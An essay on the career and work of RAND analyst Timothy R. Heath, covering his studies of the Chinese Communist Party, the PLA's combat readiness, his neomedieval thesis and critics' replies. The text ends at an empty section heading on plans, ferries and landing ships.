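# Timothy R. Heath: his career, his work on China's military, and where artificial intelligence enters it

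## Education and government service, to 2014

Timothy R. Heath is an American analyst of Chinese politics and military affairs. Since October 2014 he has worked at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for policymakers. Before that he spent about fifteen years studying China in the US military and intelligence services. RAND's list of his publications, *Timothy R. Heath*, has more than sixty titles from 2015 to 2026, most of them on Chinese strategy, the Chinese armed forces and US-China rivalry.

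Heath now draws attention mainly for a view he reached late in his career, that China's military exists first to keep the ruling party in power and is poorly prepared for a major war. Many specialists reject it. In a 2025 interview on Secrets and Spies, a podcast on espionage and geopolitics, he said the reaction was polarised, with sharp criticism from experts he knew personally. He also called the first twenty years of his research "pretty standard conventional analysis". Little of his work concerns artificial intelligence. One 2025 publication on the RAND list is about whether adopting artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) could start a civil war in America.

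### Degrees and years of service

Heath studied philosophy as an undergraduate at the College of William and Mary, then took a master's degree in Asian studies at George Washington University. He speaks fluent Mandarin. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress, published these details in biographies when he testified before it. The fullest biography, USCC's *Timothy Heath*, is probably from 2017, when he was still working on a doctorate in political science at George Mason University.

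He finished the doctorate in 2021, while at RAND. In *Political Requirements for Economic Upgrade in Single-Party Authoritarian Regimes*, Heath (2021) asked why some one-party states carry out large economic reforms and others fail. He compared three episodes in China since the 1990s with the Soviet Union in the 1980s and Taiwan under the Kuomintang in the 1970s, and concluded that success requires strong central leadership, weak elite opposition and a cohesive public. His second book, *The Autocrat's Predicament* (2023), is on the same subject.

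The date of Heath's master's degree is less clear. In March 2012, a blogger who reposted the abstract of *What Does China Want?* (2012), Heath's journal article on Chinese national strategy, called him a master's student at George Washington University. But Rielage's (2016) review of Heath's first book, *China's New Governing Party Paradigm*, describes him as an analyst at US Pacific Command in 2012. He may have been finishing the degree while working, or the blogger may have copied an old byline.

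His biographies differ slightly on how long he served. Two USCC biographies headed *Timothy Heath*, one from 2017 and one earlier, give more than sixteen years in the US military and government, at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. USCC's *Timothy R. Heath*, which must date from 2023 or later because it names his second book, gives "over fifteen years" in government, and Heath said about fifteen on the podcast. These figures don't really conflict, because the higher one combines military and civilian work, while the lower one may omit some of the military time or be a round number. Counting back sixteen years from October 2014 gives a start in about 1998.

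The number of books listed in Heath's biographies depends mostly on when they were written. The 2017 biography lists "one book", his 2014 study of the Chinese Communist Party. A Florida Gulf Coast University speaker's note still lists one, although it already gives him the doctorate, and Small Wars Journal's *Timothy R. Heath* lists two. The correct number as of 2023 is two, excluding his RAND reports and his chapters in other people's volumes.

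None of these biographies gives his branch of the military, his rank or his early postings. On the podcast he spoke only of "various" intelligence agencies. The public record gives specifics only from 2009.

### The China Strategic Focus Group

Heath spent his last five years in government as senior analyst of the China Strategic Focus Group at US Pacific Command, which oversees American forces across Asia and the Pacific. The command became Indo-Pacific Command in 2018, and the Pentagon restored the old name in June 2026, as Simkins reported in *Fair winds, INDOPACOM* (2026).

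Admiral Robert Willard, then the commander, set up four strategic focus groups in 2009, covering China, India, America's alliances in the region and North Korea. Heath therefore joined at or near the beginning. An official news story, Miles's *Strategy Groups Enhance Pacom's Regional Understanding, Engagement* (2012), describes how the groups worked. Each had five or six members. William McKinney, who directed the North Korea group, called them "in-house, mini think tanks". Desk officers had to keep up with daily operations, but the focus groups had time to read published reports, work out what a country was doing and why, and draw out the strategic implications for the commander. They also advised him on how a foreign government would take an American message or move.

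The China group focused on relations between the U.S. and Chinese militaries. Its director, David Dorman, had handled East Asia policy as a senior staffer in Congress, and some of his analysts had served in China as attachés. Dorman told Miles about a visit to China by Willard's successor, Admiral Samuel Locklear, who began by congratulating his hosts on a deep-sea dive and a manned docking in space, both of which had taken place only weeks earlier. Locklear had thought of this himself, Dorman said, but it was the kind of understanding the group was meant to provide.

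The group continued after Heath left. In June 2026, U.S. Pacific Command still had a page for the group's director, a former State Department and Defense Intelligence Agency official. The group also helps convene outside scholars. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The PLA in a Complex Security Environment* (2025) collects papers from a 2023 conference that the group organised with the bureau and the University of Virginia's Miller Center.

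### An army that belongs to a party

Most of what Heath has written depends on the fact that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and not to the state. The party built the PLA as its own army in the civil war that brought it to power in 1949. It later used the PLA against its opponents at home, most notoriously in 1989, when soldiers shot protesters around Tiananmen Square.

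The party controls the organisation at every level. The Central Military Commission is at the top, and its chairman is normally the party's general secretary. Xi Jinping took both posts on the same day in November 2012, whereas his predecessor, Hu Jintao, became chairman nearly two years after becoming general secretary. These details come from an issue of the newsletter *China Brief* on that month's party congress (Mattis, Lam and colleagues, 2012). Lam also counted 41 soldiers and paramilitary police among the 205 full members of the party's new Central Committee, which by tradition reserves a fifth of its seats for the armed forces. Lower down, as Heath explained on the podcast, every commander serves alongside a commissar, an officer trained in politics and ideology who has equal authority and can veto the commander's decisions. Party committees inside the units must also approve all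 major decisions.

In early 2014 Xi kept repeating that the PLA must "absolutely obey the commands of the Party". *Newest Small Leading Group*, an article in the March issue of the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, attributes this repetition to problems with the bureaucracy. Few people doubted that Xi could command military operations, but officers had successfully resisted attempts to reorganise their own institutions. Heath had written about that resistance in *China Brief* a month earlier.

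### Reading the party's documents

*What Does China Want?*, a 2012 article in *Asian Security*, shows how Heath used official party documents in his early work. Foreign analysts disagreed about whether China had a national strategy, and Heath argued that they had overlooked the one its leaders had published. He defined a national strategy as a desired end state and guidance on the objectives, ways and means that support it. China had no single document under that title, but Heath argued that the party's constitution and work report contained these elements. The work report is the long policy statement that the general secretary delivers to each party congress, and the latest one then dated from 2007.

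He applied the method to current events in *China Brief*, which the Jamestown Foundation, a private nonprofit in Washington, published every two weeks. His author page, Jamestown Foundation's *Timothy Heath*, includes six articles from his Pacific Command years. In the first, in the November 2012 issue already mentioned, he read the new work report as a preview of Xi's policies for the next five years. Others covered a defence white paper, a party education campaign and a forum on diplomacy towards China's neighbours. In the last, in the June 2014 issue by Cohen, Leibold and colleagues (2014), he connected Beijing's growing irritation with American alliances to the economic integration of Asia.

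*Restructuring the Military*, published in China Brief on 7 February 2014, best shows how Heath connected slogans to policy. The party had announced three months earlier that it would restructure the armed forces. Heath compared this plan with three earlier reorganisations, in which the PLA cut a million personnel (1985), half a million (1997) and 200,000 (2003). He then asked why such changes take so long.

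His explanation starts with legitimacy, the public's acceptance that a government has the right to rule. The CCP, he argued, rests its legitimacy on the claim that its theory gives it special access to the truth about Chinese society. If that is so, leaders cannot simply change policy. They have to change the theory first, and Heath described the process in four steps:

1. Party analysts assess the country's situation and write up the main obstacles to its development as "principal contradictions".
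2. The leadership answers with a theoretical concept that interprets those contradictions and prescribes a response in every field, the military included.
3. From the concept it derives strategic and policy guidance.
4. Officials carry the guidance out, through indoctrination and political campaigns on one side and plans and inspections on the other.

Heath used Hu's "scientific development concept" as his worked example. The party had recognised the need for more balanced growth in a 1997 congress report. It agreed on its assessments by 2002, Hu introduced the concept in 2003, and the 2007 congress turned it into guidance. After taking over the Central Military Commission in 2004, Hu gave the PLA a new set of tasks, the "historic missions". Years of study sessions, political campaigns and incremental reforms followed in the PLA and elsewhere, and Heath credited Hu's team with considerable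 progress on parts of the agenda. But when Hu left office, neither the economy nor the PLA had undergone the structural change the guidance called for.

Heath offered two reasons. The simpler was that major reorganisations seemed to wait until a congress had written the relevant theory into the party's guiding ideology, as congresses did with Deng Xiaoping's in 1997, Jiang Zemin's in 2002 and Hu's in 2012. These are only three cases, and each leader's ideas were adopted only around the time he died or stepped down, so they cannot show whether the theory or the new leader made the difference. Heath seems to have put more weight on the second reason, which was that building consensus step by step had stopped working by 2009 because generals and officials who profited from the old arrangements blocked reform. Xi was therefore centralising power to force reform through, and whether the PLA would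 change depended on whether he succeeded.

Party documents could show a careful reader what the party intended and roughly when it would announce it, but they were not enough to judge whether it would succeed. By Heath's own account, Hu had a decade of approved theory and guidance and still got no restructuring, so Heath also had to consider interests and power. His example was General Gu Junshan, a deputy head of logistics, who reportedly defied the PLA's attempts to discipline him until Hu went around the military and sent in the party's own disciplinary body. Heath called the PLA a "political military" here and worried that power struggles could draw it in. He did not yet argue that politics made it bad at fighting, though he did think its command structure was obsolete.

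According to Jamestown, China's official Xinhua news agency and Taiwan's *WantChinaTimes* both based stories on Heath's article. Chinese state journalists thus found his account of their party's procedures usable. That is some credit to an analyst on the staff of an American military command, but it does little to show whether he was right.

### *China's New Governing Party Paradigm*

Heath's first book, *China's New Governing Party Paradigm*, applies the same reading to the party as a whole. Heath (2014) argued that the CCP had changed its idea of itself for the first time since its founding in 1921, from a revolutionary party to a governing party with a duty to meet its people's varied needs and restore China as a great power. The party calls the second aim "national rejuvenation", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any policy. Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry on the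 term, *great rejuvenation of the chinese nation*, lists Heath's book among its references. The book came out in December 2014, two months after he joined RAND.

The fullest independent account is Siekmann's (2016) German-language review of *China's New Governing Party Paradigm*. Heath concentrated on 2002 to 2013, when he saw the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) standardising its ideology, organisation and activities. Lopsided growth, rising inequality and heavy pollution had convinced its leaders that they would have to govern more competently to stay in power. A revolutionary party could dismiss unmet demands on ideological grounds, but a governing party needs trained administrators and regular procedures for making decisions and choosing officials. Heath also saw a danger that the change might leave the CCP "hollowed out" and appearing to exist only to protect a privileged elite.

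His evidence was mainly the party's own words. The USC U.S.-China Institute's *Timothy Heath on China's New Governing Party Paradigm* reproduces the publisher's claim that the book is the first to draw its analysis primarily from authoritative Chinese sources. Siekmann found the argument convincing, not least because of the quotations from Jiang, Hu and Xi. He recommended the long appendix of documents and chronologies to other researchers but thought the book too demanding for beginners.

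Heath expected the party to stop trying to regulate nearly every part of daily life and confine itself to political, ideological and strategic leadership. That expectation has held up badly. On the podcast eleven years later, he described Xi's "centralization and crackdown". The weakness of the method is fairly clear here, because what a party says about its intended role is poor evidence of how far it will hold back once it feels threatened.

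Siekmann's one complaint about substance was that describing the PLA as first of all a party army was not really new. Heath (2014) gave the subject a chapter subtitled "Towards a Professional Political PLA", which suggests that he then thought an army could become more professional while staying political. He later argued that political control reduces fighting ability.

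## RAND studies of Chinese strategy and great-power rivalry, 2014 to 2023

In October 2014 Heath left government for RAND, where he is now a senior international defense researcher. RAND is a private organisation, but the Pentagon commissions much of its work on defence, including three of the four works discussed here. The preface to *China's Quest for Global Primacy* (Heath, Grossman and Clark, 2021) describes how one such study was produced. The Office of the Secretary of Defense paid for it. The team worked within a federally funded research and development center, which the government finances and a private organisation runs. Two specialists reviewed the draft. The team finished the research in August 2020, and Pentagon officials then checked it for security before RAND published it.

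Heath also briefs officials and writes for general readers. Between May 2015 and August 2019, World Politics Review published ten of his briefings, most of them on China's growing reach, including its island-building, its navy, its rivalry with Japan and a reported base in Cambodia.

RAND's list of his publications doesn't separate the studies he led from those he contributed to. He is the first of three authors on each of the three Pentagon studies below, a position that usually goes to the person who led the work. He alone wrote *U.S. Strategic Competition with China* (Heath, 2021), a short introduction to the subject. But he is fourth of eight authors on *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare* (Cozad, Engstrom and colleagues), a report on how China judges the military balance, and outsiders can't tell which of its conclusions are his.

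### How China might overtake the United States

China has never published a strategy for competing with the United States, and it may not have one. In *China's Quest for Global Primacy*, Heath and his co-authors tried to outline what such a strategy might be, to give American planners something concrete to plan against. They considered what Beijing would count as success and how it might achieve it.

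The authors worked mainly from unclassified Chinese documents because they reasoned that Chinese officials drafting a strategy would use the same material. Like Heath's 2014 article on military reform, the report includes a four-step account of how the party makes policy. The authors derived an end state for the middle of the century from the party's stated goals, then derived objectives for 2035 from that end state.

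Heath and colleagues listed seven conditions for Chinese success. China would avoid war with the United States, though not necessarily proxy wars or military crises. The United States would remain powerful but clearly inferior, accept China as the global leader, and mostly refrain from harming Chinese interests. China would have primacy across much of Eurasia, the Middle East and Africa, chiefly as a patron of client states, while American primacy shrank to the Americas. The two countries would manage disputes according to norms that China upheld and cooperate largely on Chinese terms.

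China would rely mainly on money and diplomacy to keep Europe and the United States divided, hold Russia as a junior partner, weaken American alliances in Asia and build up clients elsewhere. The armed forces would support this effort by making war in the Asia-Pacific look too dangerous for the United States to risk, and by backing up "gray-zone" activities, meaning pressure that changes the status quo in small steps without open fighting. Under this strategy, China should put off settling Taiwan's status until it had won the wider competition, because the risk of escalation grows as the rivalry intensifies. So Heath already doubted in 2021 that an early invasion would serve China's interests, although he took its ambitions very seriously.

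The authors recommended that Washington strengthen its alliances, court developing countries and invest in international institutions, even if that sometimes meant granting China more influence in them. They called conventional military superiority the "bedrock" of any strategy to counter China. They also wanted planners to prepare for clashes far from Taiwan, such as along China's overseas trade and investment routes, and to leave room for reassurance and cooperation.

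The authors said that they had constructed the strategy on which this analysis rests, and they warned readers not to take it as a prediction. Documents can show that a strategy fits the party's stated goals, but not that its leaders have adopted it, and a hurried reader could easily mistake the seven conditions for a Chinese plan. The authors also wrote that the most critical factors in the competition were domestic: which country had the more innovative economy, the better-governed society and the more responsive politics. They left those factors outside the study, but Heath spent much of the next two years on them.

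### Scenarios of a worldwide war

The next report, *The Return of Great Power War* (2022), by Heath, Kristen Gunness and Tristan Finazzo, starts from a scenario in which China has nearly reached global primacy. The authors asked how a war for leadership of the international system might then unfold, and how China's armed forces might fight it. According to RAND, they drew on trends in geopolitics and warfare, the record of past great powers, patterns in wars between states, and what they called "research-grounded speculation". The Office of the Secretary of Defense again funded the work.

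In the first scenario, a low-intensity conflict, China and the United States fight mostly through partner countries and armed groups, across much of the world and in every domain, including cyberspace and outer space. Both militaries are under immense strain because they are also dealing with transnational threats and with partners who need help. Neither side can win quickly, and the conflict goes on for years, ending only when one of them accepts a subordinate position.

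The high-intensity war grows out of the first when one side tires of inconclusive fighting and tries to force a result. Each side then sets out to destroy the other's ability to wage war. The authors expected China to favour cheaper and less risky methods: long-range precision strikes, cyber operations and support for irregular forces. It might fire missiles at targets throughout the Indo-Pacific to destroy American military power. Even if the war began with modest aims, the authors thought both sides would find it hard to resist escalating, and that the risk of the war reaching the most destructive levels was extremely high.

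Heath presented the study to a military audience in January 2023. NSI's summary of the talk, *The Return of Great Power War* (2023), adds that China would be pursuing regional hegemony in the low-intensity case but fighting for national survival in the high-intensity one. Heath compared the rivalry with the Cold War and noted that China was building a military that would eventually project more power than the Soviet Union's had. He said both countries would have to mobilise their politics, economies and industries on a large scale in a high-intensity war.

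The study covers more than the war over Taiwan that NSI describes. Its authors told planners to think of a series of connected clashes in many places over many years. They judged low-intensity war the more likely kind and advised the United States to get better at fighting it. They also recommended securing choke points in the Middle East and along the Indian Ocean, building alliances, and buying weapons that give an information advantage or blunt long-range strikes.

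The scenarios help planners consider a wider range of wars, but they give little indication of how likely any of those wars is, because they all assume that China is close to global primacy. Within five months of the briefing, Heath was arguing that neither country could carry out the mobilisation he had described.

### The neomedieval thesis

Heath had been moving towards that argument for some time. The subtitle of his chapter in a 2022 collection, *US-China Strategic Rivalry*, already placed great-power competition "in the Post-industrial Age". The full version came in June 2023, in a study for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office concerned with long-term military competition. There Heath, Kong and Dale-Huang (2023), in *U.S.-China rivalry in a neomedieval world*, asked how the rivalry would work if both states were growing weaker. They proposed that the world had entered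 a "neomedieval" era in about 2000. Five trends define it:

- **Weakening states.** Governments lose legitimacy and the capacity to govern.
- **Fragmenting societies.** National solidarity fades and competing identities matter more.
- **Imbalanced economies.** Growth slows and mainly benefits a small minority, while illicit trade expands.
- **Pervasive threats.** Pandemics, natural disasters and violent groups rival foreign armies as dangers.
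- **Informal warfare.** Private forces, sieges, civil wars and loose coalitions of states and armed groups become common again.

Heath explained the cause in *Not-So-Great Powers*, an essay he published in The National Interest alongside the report. Industrialisation had given a few Western countries unusually strong and cohesive states, which peaked in the 1950s and 1960s. From the 1970s, rising wages made their manufacturing less competitive. Growth slowed, inequality rose and institutions decayed. In a 2024 interview with Radio New Zealand, he called the modern industrial period an anomaly in human history. In his view, the world is now returning to something closer to normal.

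The military consequences follow from what governments can ask of their people. The great wars of the last two centuries depended on huge armies of citizen-soldiers and on publics willing to support them for years. Heath wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing has mobilised its citizens against the other or seems able to in the foreseeable future. Both rely mainly on volunteers and contractors. China conscripts perhaps a third of its military personnel, but Heath read this as a sign of weakness, since the country can't attract enough qualified volunteers.

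Without mass mobilisation, he argued, total war like the Second World War is almost impossible. Modern weapons are slow and expensive to replace, and military budgets compete with welfare spending. A long conflict remains possible, but it would be weak and intermittent. The rivals might fight through proxies or stir up unrest in each other's countries, and break off repeatedly to deal with trouble at home. Direct combat, if it happened at all, might consist of scattered clashes between fairly small forces, followed by temporary settlements that left the main disputes open. This is close to the low-intensity scenario of 2022, but without the expectation that either side could escalate to a decisive war.

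The recommendations also changed from two years earlier, when they had rested on conventional superiority. The report's key findings, which the blog post *Neomedievalism* (2025) reproduces, give domestic and transnational threats and attacks on a government's legitimacy at least as much priority as deterring conventional attack. Heath and his co-authors now advised conserving military resources and avoiding major war. They also expected that weak public support would make armed forces more dependent on mercenaries, unmanned systems and coalition partners, and that a rival's fragile legitimacy would become a tempting target.

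Williams (2008) had already set out the basic idea in *From the New Middle Ages to a New Dark Age*, urging American strategists to drop their state-centred assumptions and think in terms of fragmented authority and "no-go" zones. Williams concluded that security in this century had little to do with military conflict between states. Heath kept great-power rivalry in his analysis and asked what it would look like between weakened powers, which is a more useful question for a defence ministry.

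### Objections to the thesis

The war in Ukraine is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Heath's forecast. He told Radio New Zealand that the Russian government is afraid to conscript its people and fills its ranks with convicts, foreigners and the poor. Much of this is true, but Russia also called up about 300,000 reservists in September 2022, Ukraine has drafted soldiers throughout the war, and both sides have kept up intense conventional fighting for years. Heath's forecast was about the United States and China, so Ukraine doesn't refute it. But the war does show that a government with doubtful popular support can still raise a large army, by paying some people and compelling others, and keep it fighting, so enthusiasm may matter less than he assumed.

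A related paper, *Ghost in the Machine* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), argues that Western countries put too much faith in unmanned systems and underrate the value of large numbers of troops, and that this reflects their culture more than the demands of war. If so, the substitutes Heath expects weak states to use will not be good enough. His conclusion could still hold, because a government that needs a mass army and can't raise one has even more reason to avoid a major war. But it would have to recognise its weakness in time, and governments have often misjudged their own strength.

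His explanation also fits the West better than China. He treats deindustrialisation as the root of the problem, yet China has the largest manufacturing sector in the world. Heath answered in the same interview that China is no exception, because its growth has slowed and its government admits that it can't meet its people's needs. That may well be true, but it is a different cause from the one he gave for Europe and America, which makes his claim of a single worldwide transformation less convincing.

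In *Signs of Neo-Medievalism are real; but not an inevitable fate*, Diriöz (2024) agreed that the signs were real but argued that better governance and international cooperation could still prevent a neomedieval age. He also noted that the idea of the Middle Ages is Eurocentric, since much of the world had no "Dark Ages" to return to. Heath had addressed the first point a year earlier in *The National Interest*, writing that trends on this scale can at best be delayed or mitigated. He thought rebuilding the state's capacity and legitimacy was worthwhile and would be a central task of the rivalry, but that even in the best case both countries would be weaker than they were in the twentieth century. He gave reasons to expect decline, mainly slowing growth, but none that rules out a recovery. Diriöz didn't explain how weakened governments would manage the cooperation he prescribed.

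### *The Autocrat's Predicament*

Heath's second book, also from 2023, returns to his dissertation's question of why so few one-party regimes manage to upgrade their economies. A commercial academic press published it, and RAND lists it as an external publication. For China, upgrading means moving from extensive growth, which comes from adding labour and capital, to intensive growth, which comes from using them more productively.

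In *The Autocrat's Predicament*, Heath answers with a theory of the "enabling condition". Reform threatens officials and business interests that profit from the existing system, so they resist it. A leader can overcome their resistance by enlisting the public to pressure them. To do this, the regime needs the dissertation's three conditions (strong leadership, weak elite opposition and a united public) at the same time. The political scientist Joseph Fewsmith noted in an endorsement printed with the publisher's description that efforts to shore up one of the three tend to weaken the others, which is the predicament in the book's title.

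Heath tested the theory on five episodes, and his chapter titles indicate how he judged each of them:

| Episode | Years | Heath's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| China under Deng Xiaoping and after | 1991–1997 | A triumph for Deng that left a "toxic" political legacy |
| China under Hu Jintao | 2004–2010 | Professionalisation failed to win over opposing elites |
| China under Xi Jinping | 2013–2020 | A fragmented public undermined centralisation |
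| Taiwan under the Kuomintang | 1973–1979 | Success, under the threat of a popular movement led by elites |
| Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev | 1985–1990 | Weak leadership and strong elite opposition doomed reform |

The book also uses the same cases as Heath's dissertation, so it almost certainly grew out of that work. His interest in the subject goes back further, to a 2014 article on Hu's stalled military reforms and a 2017 article, *The Brutal Politics of China's Economic Overhaul*.

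He concluded that China's political situation is unfavourable for building a highly productive economy. The book is theoretical and makes no policy recommendations for Washington, but another endorser, Bruce Dickson, drew from it a warning to Chinese leaders that modernisation requires at least limited political liberalisation. That goes further than the three conditions, none of which includes liberalisation, and Taiwan met them in the 1970s under martial law. Five cases, three of them from one country, are also thin evidence for a general theory, because it is hard to separate the effect of the three conditions from other differences, such as Taiwan's access to American markets.

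By 2023, Heath was writing less about what China wanted and more about what it could do, though he still contributed that year to RAND reports on Chinese military planning and on Taiwan's ability to resist an attack. In August he argued in RealClearWorld that any discussion of a US-China war had to consider declining state legitimacy and capacity. On the 2025 podcast he described his paper from that year, which questioned the PLA's combat readiness, as partly a follow-on to his research on this worldwide crisis of legitimacy.

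## The argument that China's military is not built for war, 2018 to 2026

Heath told Secrets and Spies that conventional analysis during his first twenty years of work depicted the PLA as more or less a "near-peer" of the US military, and that his doubts grew as he studied its politics and inner workings. Those twenty years ended between 2018 and 2020, depending on where the count starts. His RAND studies of 2021 and 2022 still took China's conventional strength very seriously, so the change in his views took longer to show. It also began earlier than he suggested, because he had put some of his doubts in writing by 2019.

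### Doubts about competence, 2019

Heath testified before the USCC in February 2019 and answered its follow-up questions in writing in April. The commissioners asked whether Beijing's doubts about the PLA would also restrain it against neighbours such as Vietnam and India. In *The Consolidation of Political Power in China Under Xi Jinping* (2019), he defined the PLA's "operational deficit" as mainly the leadership's scepticism that its forces could carry out their missions competently. He thought the PLA had plenty of weapons for its most likely conflicts, apart from a few shortages such as amphibious transport. But he doubted that it could use them well, because it had not fought a war since invading Vietnam in 1979, its command reforms were incomplete, and corruption persisted.

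A botched operation would also embarrass China, which wanted to rival the United States as a provider of security in Asia. Heath therefore expected China to fight its first battle of the century only under very favourable conditions.

This falls short of calling the PLA a near-peer, so his later account of his own career is slightly oversimplified. In 2019 he had no explanation for the PLA's faults and described them as unfinished work. He also warned that if Beijing became more confident in its forces, it might take larger risks and even provoke crises. By 2025 he had come to think that the faults resulted from what the party wanted its army for, which would make them much harder to fix.

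### Taiwan and the question of intent

Before reaching that explanation, Heath spent two years studying whether China's leaders intended to attack Taiwan at all. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American commanders warned that Taiwan might be next. That December, *Is China Planning to Attack Taiwan?* (Heath, 2022) examined the evidence the commanders cited most.

Heath accepted the well-known intelligence that Xi had told the PLA to have military options ready by 2027, but he asked where Xi had given the order. A decision to abandon peaceful unification would belong to the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest leadership body, and there was no evidence that it had met to make one. He thought Xi had more likely spoken at the yearly meeting of the Central Military Commission, which can only prepare for policies that the civilian leaders have already set. Heath also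 linked the date to the PLA's hundredth anniversary in 2027, since Chinese planners often attach targets to anniversaries. Reports in the early 2000s of a secret plan to invade Taiwan by 2020 had rested on a similar misreading.

Heath also gave little weight to Xi's uncompromising statements about unification, because Jiang had said in 2002 that the question must not "drag on indefinitely" and Hu had called unification irresistible in 2012. He conceded that China's forces outclassed Taiwan's, and he saw no reason to doubt American commanders' warnings about the threat to their own. His only objection on the military balance was that war games seldom cover more than the first few days, and that nobody can know how a war will go after that. At this stage, his argument hardly depended on the PLA being bad at fighting.

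He developed the point about intent for the USCC in June 2024. Heath (2024), in *Is China Prepared for War?*, separated three activities that commentators tend to run together:

- **Military preparedness** is the training, buying and planning that armed forces do whether or not their leaders expect a war.
- **National war preparation** consists of changes outside the military, in politics, industry or medicine for example, that make it easier to fight.
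- **Mobilisation** moves part or all of a society onto a war footing, through conscription and large transfers of civilian resources.

Heath found ample evidence of military preparedness in China, but little evidence of national preparation for war and no evidence of mobilisation. China spent under 2 percent of its GDP on defence, or slightly more allowing for underreporting, while Russia was spending 6 to 9 percent. Chinese hospitals were prepared at most for an earthquake. Party officials still earned promotion by delivering economic growth and social stability. Surveys showed little public support for a war over Taiwan, and less if the United States might join in. Heath knew of no faction in the elite that wanted such a war, and he concluded that China lacked a "constituency for war".

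The distinction is useful, because a good deal of alarming commentary treats ordinary military activity as a sign that war is near. But it also makes Heath's view hard to test against new weapons, bases or exercises, since he can class any of them as preparedness. His Russian example also fits his argument poorly. Russia prepared for years, as he noted, but it invaded Ukraine without mobilising and tried to mobilise only when the first assault stalled. A leader who expects a quick victory may skip many of the steps Heath tells analysts to watch for.

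### Political and warfighting militaries

In January 2025 RAND published *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, in which Heath turned from China's intentions to the PLA itself. Heath (2025) started from the claim that building an army for one purpose makes it less suitable for others. Rulers who fear their own generals promote loyal officers over able ones, divide the command and keep decisions at the top. These measures, which political scientists call coup-proofing, make the army safer for the ruler but worse in battle. Heath cited research by Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt on wars between states from 1967 to 1999 as evidence that the two effects go together.

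A year later, Heath (2026) named the two kinds of army in *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars*, an article for the website Lawfare. He called most of the world's armed forces "political militaries", whose main work is keeping a government secure. He classed a small minority, including those of the United States and Israel, as "warfighting militaries", which promote on merit and train realistically for war against well-equipped foreign opponents. His standard example of a political military is that of Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which lost badly in 1991 and 2003, although by Heath's account it had more troops and tanks than the coalitions it faced.

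In the 2025 paper, Heath compared the PLA with both types on personnel, command, training, research, operations and armaments. He judged that politics came first in all of them except armaments, where he called the evidence ambiguous. He cites commanders who asked party committees whether a malfunctioning submarine should surface and whether a ship should rescue stranded fishermen, and complaints in Chinese media about commissars who don't know how to issue commands. He also reports that between a third and a half of the output of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading think tank, deals with politics and ideology.

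The most detailed reply comes from Eli Tirk, a researcher at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. In *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, Tirk (2026) argues that this picture is out of date because Xi has changed the system. PLA rules now separate the duties of commanders and commissars. Political officers on submarines must pass the same qualifications as other officers, and company commanders often swap roles with political instructors in exercises. New promotion criteria give military competence the same weight as loyalty. Tirk refers to his opponents in the text as "some analysts" and names Heath only in the endnotes, where he cites the 2025 paper five times.

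Some of this describes what the PLA hopes to achieve. Tirk wrote that the changes "could eventually" make political officers more proficient. The PLA has promised better combat readiness in every version of its political work regulations since 1930, which Heath had already given as a reason for caution. But the changes on submarines are specific, and they weaken Heath's picture of a co-commander who knows only ideology.

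Tirk has a stronger case against Heath's best-known number, that PLA personnel spend up to 40 percent of their training time on politics. Tirk objected that the original source covered only the initial training of enlisted soldiers, and the notes to Heath's paper largely support this. A correction in March 2025 replaced the first source, an article in *The Economist*, with a PLA regulation that sets 40 percent for enlistees and 20 to 30 percent for other units. The regulation dates from 2015 or earlier, and Xi's main reorganisation began in 2015. Heath gave the whole range on the podcast, but in Lawfare he again wrote "up to 40 percent" for military personnel in general. The lower range is fairer for most of the force, though it is still a lot of time to take from combat training. Tirk thinks some "political" sessions deal with practical problems of command, but also calls indoctrination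 a "time suck".

Heath acknowledged that the historical evidence for the theory is mixed. The Soviet, German and Japanese armies of the Second World War combined ideological and professional training and fought well. He answered that Stalin had to demote his commissars before the Red Army improved, and that the German army owed its skill to an older tradition. He also accepted that zeal can help guerrillas, who need less technical skill. These answers are reasonable, but they reduce the theory from a rule to a tendency, because a determined government can lessen the handicap of political control, sometimes in the middle of a war.

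### What the buildup is for

If China's leaders expect no major war, their military spending needs another explanation. The official defence budget rose from about $22 billion in 2003 to $231 billion in 2024. Most specialists attribute the growth to Taiwan, and Heath said on the podcast that he had believed this for many years.

Heath's alternative explanation starts with the party's legitimacy, which now depends on prosperity and national pride that the party can't fully deliver. He argued that the PLA helps by protecting shipping and Chinese workers abroad, rescuing people after disasters, and putting on parades and displays of advanced weapons. Pressure on Taiwan and other neighbours also makes the leadership look strong, with few drawbacks. None of this requires an army that can win a major war. Heath had first planned the paper as a companion to *Political Legitimacy and the People's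 Liberation Army*, a longer RAND study of how changes in the party's legitimacy have affected the PLA. According to Heath, the study showed that the decline in legitimacy has profoundly affected the PLA's willingness to risk war.

Heath added an institutional argument in *China's National Security* (November 2025). He wrote that since 2013 a civilian-led National Security Commission has taken over handling external dangers, leaving the PLA to provide "strategic support". On this reading, Chinese leaders see Taiwan in peacetime mainly as a political problem of separatism and foreign interference. He still counted winning a war, if one came, among the PLA's duties. He went further on George Mason University's podcast *The Truth Behind Chinese Military With Timothy Heath and John Gordon* (2026). There he called the PLA's posture towards Taiwan defensive, while agreeing that the PLA was building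 forces it could use against the island.

Tirk answered that the party no longer needs the PLA to hold down the population, because the People's Armed Police does that. Xi put this paramilitary force under the sole control of the central party leadership in 2018, and it helped suppress the protests in Hong Kong. The point is sound, but it does little to weaken Heath's argument, because he thinks the PLA now serves the party mostly through prestige and protection, and seldom through force at home.

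Tirk's other, more serious objection is that the missions Heath classes as political also train the PLA for war. Since 2008 its navy has learned to operate far from home by escorting merchant ships. In a 2024 exercise in Tanzania, the PLA practised moving and supplying a battalion over a long distance. PLA writers describe putting pressure on neighbours as a way to "use the enemy to train the troops". If one activity can serve both purposes, the trade-off at the centre of Heath's theory is weaker than he suggests, at least outside the classroom and the command post.

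A commentary in Firstpost, an Indian news outlet, made a related complaint about the 2025 paper. It said that although Deng played down the danger of a major war, he also told the PLA in 1985 to prepare for "local war", so the PLA still had fighting to plan for even without a great threat. Heath's November article does take account of that doctrine.

### Plans, ferries and landing ships

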